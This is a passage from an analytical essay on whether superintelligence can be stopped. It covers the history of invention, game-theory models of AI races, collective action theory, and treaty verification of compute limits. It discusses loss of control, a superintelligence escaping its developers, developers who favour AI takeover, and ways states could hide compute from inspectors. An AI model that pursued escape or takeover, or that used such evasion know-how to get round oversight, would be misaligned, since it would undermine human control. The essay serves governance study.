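| 30 | 96% |
| 29 | 95% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing one team out of thirty changes almost nothing, as the history of multiple discovery suggests, but a prohibition that nearly all of them obey changes a great deal. Without Bell, the world would still have had the telephone, because Gray was free to carry on, with investors and a patent office ready to reward him. The case does not show what would have happened if every industrial country had forbidden telephones. Multiple discovery shows that an invention does not depend on one inventor, and people who propose a common prohibition can accept that.

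The model leaves out a factor that supports Barnett and colleagues. As knowledge and equipment improve, each remaining team's chance of success rises, so a prohibition may have to become stricter over time to have the same effect.

### Inventions that nobody made

The claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible has some quantitative support. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, asked the AI model Claude to estimate when 166 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 first became feasible. According to the extracts in (Roughly) Daily, 90% appeared within 50 years of Claude's estimate of when they became straightforward to make. All of the inventions made after 1900 did, and three quarters of those appeared within ten years. Potter warns that the dates are an AI's best guesses.

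A larger problem is that his list contains only inventions that somebody made. If people in 1900 could have made a thousand useful things, quickly made two hundred and never thought of the rest, the list would look the same. Unmade inventions leave no patents or prototypes, so nobody can count them.

There may be a great many possible technologies. In *Technology as a Search Problem*, Potter (2026) describes invention as a search through all possible arrangements of parts and natural effects, and repeats a rough calculation by Clancy, which starts from the 272 named equations Wikipedia listed as describing regularities in nature. If a technology can either use or not use each regularity, there are 2^272 combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. People will never try most of them. Clancy says history could still be predictable, since the useful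 part of that space may be small and inventors may reach it by many paths.

Delays are hard to interpret too. The bicycle looks as if it could have been invented centuries earlier, but *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (Crawford, 2019) lists possible obstacles, including poor roads and the lack of cheap steel, hollow tubes and good bearings. A determinist can often explain a late invention by finding a missing prerequisite of this kind.

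Drago objects that this makes the thesis impossible to falsify. If people have not developed a possible technology, defenders of the thesis can say that the technology was not important enough or that its time has not come. Merton's theory has a similar weakness. Brooke, a historian of science, summarises Merton's view of discoveries made only once as "merely forestalled multiples", and no record of who discovered what could contradict that view. Drago's objection is fair as long as the thesis gives no date. Its defenders could answer him by naming a technology nobody has yet built, stating what it still needs, and predicting how soon somebody will build it once those needs are met.

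Research communities that lost contact with each other offer a partial test, because what one side discovers can reveal what the other missed. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. So knowledge diverges in detail when people work apart. But Clancy notes that when the Soviet and American mathematicians were reunited, there was no clear dramatic effect on the quality of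 mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas.

Single events can also change the course of history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. A nuclear war that night could have set industry back by generations. This is a sound objection to the claim that the future is already fixed, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a civilisation which survives and keeps investing in research will develop much the same technologies.

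### Changing the order on purpose

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay technologies, and their own company exists to hasten one. If so, people can also change which of two technologies comes first, provided neither depends on the other. Suppose that superintelligence is eight years away and reliable methods for controlling it are ten years away. Delaying only superintelligence by three years would reverse the order, and might decide whether humans stay in charge, even if both technologies were certain to arrive eventually.

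Deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development, and Drago cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its proponents. His main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power before they could compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew. Drago says renewables account for close to half of electricity production, which is too high, since the worldwide share was about a third in 2024. But he is right that public support helped make them cheap.

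Barnett and colleagues could reply that electricity is the same product whatever generates it, so this was an easy case. They make a similar point about nuclear power, which countries could give up because they had other fuels. Subsidies could work for AI only if some safer kind does nearly as well as the kind people want to avoid. But the energy example does show that a substitute need not exist at the outset, because people can pay to create one.

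Drago's other examples are of technologies that arrived early. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon well before there was any commercial reason to go. He argues that AI also came early because of choices that did not maximise profit, such as Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the donations that launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, and other groups might have made the same advances sooner than he supposes. But if a few decisions can bring a technology forward by even ten years, opposite decisions could presumably delay it by as much.

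Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago notes that their company, Mechanize, needs scarce talent and benefits when engineers believe that refusing to join would change nothing. This commercial interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not refute their argument. Drago has an interest too, since his company is building the kind of AI he recommends. He also argues that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. This is mistaken, because someone can consistently believe that an outcome is certain and want it sooner.

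### Discovery and use

Even a fixed order of discovery would not determine when people use a technology, or for what. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, saw a working picture phone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, he recalls that everyone expected to own one soon, but 45 years passed before he described using one with his wife. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there, in part because they needed type for thousands of characters. Wheeled toys from Mesoamerica show that people there had the idea of the wheel but did not apply it to transport.

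A determinist can point out that video calls did become ordinary and that computers now print Chinese as easily as English. For technologies that are merely convenient, a delay of decades or centuries may matter little in the long run. But the dispute over AI succession is mostly about how AI will be used. Researchers might be bound to discover how to build a system that can judge court cases, but a legislature would still have to give its rulings legal force. A later legislature could reverse that decision if people had kept the ability to run the courts themselves.

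This gap between discovery and use gives less protection against a system that can act without permission. Picture phones could spread only if people chose to install them, but a superintelligence that its developers cannot contain could begin to influence the world before any legislature has decided what it may do.

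## When rivals race: which game AI developers are playing

Somebody has to decide to build each technology, whatever order they arrive in. According to the argument from failure to agree, rivals will build superintelligence because none of them gains by holding back alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this argument. Whether it holds depends on how each developer ranks four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, only it races, or only its rival does.

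### Two games with different prospects

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but use these payoffs to represent the view of those who favour it (A's payoff comes first):

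| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Promises alone don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

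In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between states to build superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. Their payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this assurance game, A gets 10 if both hold back and 2 if it races alone. But if B races, A does better by racing too. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race, while in the assurance game, both holding back is also an equilibrium. Mistrust can still produce a race in an assurance game, but neither side has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

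The heads of two leading AI companies have stated preferences that fit the assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. These statements are weak evidence of an assurance game, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to pause and would have the same reason to say so.

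### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Suppose that winning safely is worth *V* to a developer, joint restraint is worth *R*, a disaster costs *D*, and racing brings disaster with probability *p*. A developer whose rival holds back gets *R* by doing the same. If it races, it expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint when

*p* ≥ (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *D*).

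With *V* = 10, *R* = 6 and *D* = 30, the threshold is 4/40, or 0.1. To fill in the other outcomes, suppose also that losing to a rival is worth 0, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that a disaster harms both sides equally. A's expected payoffs are then:

| Outcome | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only A races | 8 | 2 |
| Both race | 3.25 | −2 |
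| Only B races | −1.5 | −6 |

Raising the probability of disaster from 5% to 20% turns this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though the players value winning, restraint and disaster the same as before.

Nobody can measure *p* in advance, so developers act on their beliefs about it. If A believes the risk is 5% and B believes it is 20%, A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it can see that A will race, so it races too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related point about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It also cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Evidence of danger therefore encourages restraint most when it persuades the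 most optimistic developer.

Even two developers who agree about the risk each need some confidence that the other will hold back. At a risk of 20%, A gains 4 by holding back if B does too, and loses 4 if B races, so A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. At a risk of 12% the required confidence is 85%, and at 40% it is only 20%. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that the more dangerous the race, the less perfect verification has to be.

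Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Depending on how bad a disaster would be, the states find themselves in one of four situations:

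- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each wants to pause if the other does, as in the assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause.

Their formulas can be applied to two equally capable states competing for a winner-take-all prize, with technological uncertainty at their lower setting. Pausing becomes the best reply to a pause once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

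Anyone who thinks a disaster could mean human extinction will probably put its cost above 1.6. But the model assumes that pausing removes all risk, which biases it toward restraint. One state also still wins the prize after a "pause", so the pause resembles slow, careful development more than a lasting ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The model's outcome, however, depends on the beliefs of each state's decision-makers, who may disagree with the public.

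Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. Dasdan first published this framework in 2025 and corrected it in November 2026. It begins with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that technical progress would bring a 15-hour working week. Dasdan argues that firms expanded output instead because each feared losing ground to the others, and that AI developers are in the same position. A "structural tragedy" of this kind has five conditions:

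1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, which harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if nobody did.
5. Structural obstacles make agreements hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions define a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Dasdan proves that when they hold, the only equilibrium of a single round is for every player to defect. The proof does not establish that AI development meets the third condition, which is the point in dispute. In the worked example, that condition fails if developers believe the risk is above 10%.

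Dasdan also gives AI the highest score on a "Tragedy Index", above climate change and nuclear weapons, but the scores rest on Dasdan's own qualitative ratings. Dasdan counts bank runs among the tragedies but acknowledges that they are assurance games, because depositors do best to withdraw only if they expect others to. In earlier versions of the framework, Dasdan treated the persistence of these tragedies as part of the theorem, but since the correction has presented it as a hypothesis.

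### Racing to the precipice

Developers also choose how many precautions to take, a choice that the two-by-two games leave out. The best-known model of this choice comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
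3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is large, skipping them seldom changes who wins.

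In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The risk of disaster also rises by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%.

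Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
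| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, information does too. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, a leader cuts corners to stay ahead if a rival is close, but can be careful if its margin is large.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

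The finding about information depends on the model's details. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that public information is less dangerous than private information, except when even a small lead makes victory very likely. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this can outweigh the added danger when states learn they are close. The conflicting results matter for any agreement on AI, because checking on rivals also reveals their progress.

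*Racing to the Precipice* explains how competition can make AI more dangerous, but it can't show that developers are unable to stop, because in its model somebody always builds the AI. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the teams cannot make agreements or respond to one another. The model also leaves out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success (enmity above 1).

### Waiting, watching and falling behind

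*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can deploy it early or wait until it knows how to do so safely. One result is that safety improvements can backfire. In the worked example, when racing carries a 12% risk of disaster, two developers who trust each other hold back and face no risk. If research cuts the risk of racing to 8%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 8%.

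Their model also gives a different account of close races. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes a chance on using a version it does not fully understand, and catching up reduces the danger. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the danger. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they leave out states that consider defeat worse than a shared disaster.

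Some models assume that a careless developer harms only itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a number of rounds to reach a breakthrough. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but bear the risk themselves. This assumption fits a company that might be ruined by its own faulty product, but not a superintelligence that escapes control, because careful developers would suffer along with everyone else.

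A behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also used private risk. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, along with participants' attitudes to risk. This suggests that some people race because of what they expect from a rival, as they would in an assurance game. However, the participants had far less at stake than a government or an AI company.

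In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms. A firm that stops developing cannot restart, and only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster equals the percentage gain in profit from pulling ahead. For example, if another month of work would raise profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of disaster, both firms stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue.

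Competition can still push the firms further than a single firm would go. If they learn about each other's decisions too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational. Restraint is easier in the model than it would be in reality, because the model doesn't allow a firm that has stopped to secretly start again.

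### Repeated play and the move that ends the game

Developers who can restart face the same choice month after month, and repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both sides hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let *T* be the temptation payoff from racing alone, *R* the reward for joint restraint and *P* the punishment of joint racing. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*), while racing now and taking the punishment afterwards is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation therefore lasts if

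*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 2, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. This assumes that each side always notices when the other cheats. Dasdan extends the condition to imperfect detection. If each side has a 50% chance of noticing cheating in the round when it happens, the required discount factor rises to 0.67, and at a 20% chance it rises to 0.83.

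Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build this kind of threat into a model of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when capabilities outrun safety. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a rate *β*. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Stable behaviour then depends on how the risk of racing compares with two boundaries:

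- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that boundary and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable but permanent racing by both firms is not.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an opposite effect, in which making a technology safer can encourage people to deploy it. In the middle range, the threat of an endless race can sustain pacing only if the firms discover cheating soon enough, because a firm that can hide its internal models for longer builds a larger lead before its rival responds.

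In this model, the rival stays in business and can carry out its threat however large that lead becomes. A decisive advantage would change this. Suppose a developer that breaks an agreement wins for good, leaving no rival able to punish it, and collects *T* in every later round. It then gets 4 per round by cheating and 3 by cooperating, so it breaks the agreement however patient it is. If cheating brings permanent victory only with some probability, and the usual punishment otherwise, even a perfectly patient developer keeps the agreement only if that probability is at most (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), or 50% with these payoffs.

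This supports the pessimists if a developer can get from an apparently harmless position to victory before anyone responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a country that is falling behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the project. If they are right, building a decisive lead takes time, and rivals can punish the attempt before it succeeds. Otherwise, repeated play offers little protection, and restraint depends on developers believing that racing is dangerous enough to make *T* smaller than *R*, in which case they don't need the threat of punishment to keep them from racing.

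### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should believe that racing is that dangerous. They address people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and they grant those people's assumptions for the sake of argument:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
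2. Rivals who understand this will see the project as a threat to their survival, and may attack or sabotage it before it is finished.
3. A system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat its makers if it escaped their control, and a race leaves them less time to prevent this.
4. If they do control it, the few people in charge gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.
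5. Both states should therefore prefer that neither builds it, and should race only if they expect the other to.

A state has to avoid war, loss of control and domestic tyranny to benefit from winning. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, independently of the others, it would have about a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

The argument is strongest on how bad a loss of control would be. Katzke and Futerman take no general position on how likely such a loss is, although they argue that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which makes control harder. Someone who expects control to be easy can accept the third step and still want to race. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower development would improve safety less than it might seem.

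Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, but this change alone still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing is then no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, but it is still better against a rival that races, so a developer with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by showing restraint itself and by using deterrence or offers of cooperation.

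Others reply that a rival's victory would be worse than the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state could reasonably race on such grounds. In their example, the United States believes that there is a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But the 20% is a belief about what China will do, and if an agreement brought that figure below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

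In the worked example, the 10% threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a developer cannot lose a race to a rival that is holding back. But fear of losing raises how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a 20% risk of disaster, a developer that values losing at 0 has to be 50% sure. That rises to 80% if losing is as bad as a disaster, at −30, and to 92% if losing is far worse, at −100. Developers this afraid of each other are still in an assurance game, but they will race unless they have very good evidence of each other's restraint.

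Hawks could also argue that 6 is too high a value for joint restraint with an enemy that might be preparing to cheat. If joint restraint is worth only 2, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. The threshold also depends on how bad a disaster would be, and a developer that wants AI succession may not regard losing control as bad at all. If it values a takeover by AI as highly as its own victory, racing is worth 10 to it whatever the risk, so no evidence of danger will give it a reason to stop.

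## Whether stopping needs a world government

A law can restrain rival developers within one country, but no authority can do the same to rival states. In the first of his four steps, Sutton treats this as a reason humanity will not stop.

### What humanity would have to agree on

That step runs together the lack of a dominant authority and the lack of a consensus, and in his interview with Patel Sutton did not consider whether people could stop without either. At least three kinds of agreement might be at issue:

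- **Shared values:** people everywhere want roughly the same kind of future.
- **A world government:** one authority makes laws for every country and can enforce them.
- **Agreement on one rule:** everyone able to build superintelligence accepts the same limit, for whatever reason, and can find out if somebody breaks it.

Humanity has neither shared values nor a world government, but stopping requires agreement on only one rule. People can support the same limit for different reasons. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and lists possible reasons, including lost jobs, cyberattacks and data centres' electricity use. The poll suggests that a limit could win support from people who disagree about how to run the world, though it covers only one country and does not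 show that people would accept any particular limit.

States also keep many rules that no world government enforces. They have delivered each other's mail under common rules since the 1870s. Those rules are easy to keep because hardly anyone gains by breaking them, whereas a developer might gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on AI. Sutton's first step is true, but it supports his conclusion only if rivals need a higher authority to make them keep a rule they could gain by breaking.

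### How many actors there are

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act on a common interest. Suppose a shared benefit is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C* to provide. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the benefit will provide it alone only if *FV* is greater than *C*. If *V* = 100, *C* = 20 and the benefit is split equally, each member of a group of four gets 25, which is enough to justify paying the full cost. In a group of a hundred, each gets only 1, so nobody will provide it alone. Groups of intermediate size may succeed because members notice who fails to contribute. Olson thought large groups usually need coercion or a reward that only contributors receive.

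Restraint on AI is harder to provide than the collective goods in Olson's standard case, because no single actor can supply it and one actor that keeps racing might undo it. Group size therefore matters even more. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% for three actors, 60% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred.

Few actors matter at present. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names eight frontier developers and estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. All eight are American or Chinese, so two governments have legal authority over them.

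Those two governments would not be enough forever. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause, and that someone else would probably catch up after a couple of years of a joint pause. But newcomers need chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment and memory they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, so these firms' governments have less influence over China than over other countries.

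By this count, an agreement needs the United States and China first, then the few governments that control the chip supply. Olson's theory predicts that a group this small can cooperate if its members want to. The prediction would change if dangerous AI became cheap enough for thousands of groups to build.

### Rules without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. One of her examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders.

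Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to meet. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and users can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and users can settle disputes without much expense. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise, and larger systems build on smaller ones.

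An AI agreement could meet several of these conditions, since chips can be counted and inspectors could answer to the states involved. But Ostrom's villagers lived near each other for generations and shared resources that changed slowly. They could also start with small penalties, because one extra cow does not ruin a pasture. An AI agreement could do the same only if it set its limit well below the dangerous level, so that other states could respond to a first violation before it became a disaster.

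The economist Scott Barrett asked in the 1990s when a treaty between states can enforce itself, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His simplest models give a discouraging answer. Suppose that restraint costs a country 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of ten countries, including itself. If all ten hold back, each gains 7.5. Yet only a treaty of three countries is stable:

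1. Each of three members gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop too and the leaver gets nothing. All three therefore stay.
2. A fourth member would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. If it left, the other three would continue and it would gain 3 without paying anything, so it leaves.

This model fits pollution, where each country's restraint helps a little whatever the others do. AI may be different. If one racer can cause a disaster, the other members of an agreement have little reason to keep to it after a country openly leaves. A country that left would then be unable to free-ride on the others' restraint, so countries that fear the disaster have a reason to stay. This would make Barrett's free-rider problem less serious, but one country that prefers to race could still make the agreement collapse.

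Barrett also studied ways to make treaties more stable. A minimum participation rule keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined, so that none bears the burden alone. For an AI treaty, those countries would have to include the United States and China.

Trade penalties deny a valuable good to countries outside an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They work once being left out hurts a country more than complying would. Refusing to sell AI chips to outsiders would put heavy pressure on most countries, but much less on China.

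Side payments compensate countries that would otherwise lose by joining an agreement. For example, members could offer them access to supervised chips and existing AI models. But such offers are unlikely to persuade a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage, or a developer that wants AI succession.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

All these arrangements require members to detect cheating. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity and cooling, so inspectors have something physical to look for. MIRI's draft relies on this to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban's limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

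The draft combines several checks:

1. **Registration.** Within 120 days, each country declares every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It moves these clusters into monitored sites and updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. **Tracking.** Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making them.
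3. **Guarding.** Inspectors and cameras make sure that nobody removes or alters the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre.
4. **Checking use.** Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors can therefore measure power and network traffic, limit the connections between chips, and rerun part of a declared job to see if the results match.
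5. **Searching.** Governments look for undeclared sites with satellites, electricity records, sales records and informants.
6. **Challenge inspections.** If there is credible evidence of a hidden site, its host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty council's request.

The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

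A cheat might connect many small clusters instead. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how well electricity records would reveal them. A cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. That is conspicuous in a home, and few businesses have such a steady load. A power company in British Columbia had about 4,000 hidden cannabis farms stealing electricity, each using about as much as one of these clusters by Parshall's estimate. The company compared the power entering its lines with the amounts its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

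A cluster that draws its power through the meter of a large factory that pays its bills would be harder to find. Parshall concludes that inspectors would have to visit such sites in person, and that in many scenarios the United States would need roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency carries out now. Splitting a project into small sites is also risky for the cheat. If inspectors have an independent 1% chance of finding each site, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a project with 300.

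MIRI's draft allows at most 20 international challenge inspections a year in any one country, so domestic authorities would make most of those 30,000 visits. Domestic inspections may catch a private company that is hiding from its own government, but they are less effective when the government itself is hiding something. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

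### Secret projects

A government has more land, money and legal power to hide a project than a company does. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find undisguised sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, because the cooling equipment at such sites is large. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. If a state actively conceals its work, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Ordinary-looking industrial buildings are the easiest hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even 100,000 chips could operate underwater, but only if demanding conditions are met.

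At the efficiency assumed above, a hidden site of that size, with 10,000 H100s, would exceed MIRI's limit in little more than a day. Someone may already have the chips for such a site, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, including about a million whose owners cannot be identified from public information.

Defenders of a treaty can reply that chips last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if inspectors tracked all new production. A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might report it. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to informants and their families. These measures would make cheating riskier but not impossible, so a state would join only if it thought racing was dangerous enough to accept some doubt about whether its rival would comply.

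States have disagreed before about how much uncertainty to accept when verifying a treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical measurement. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

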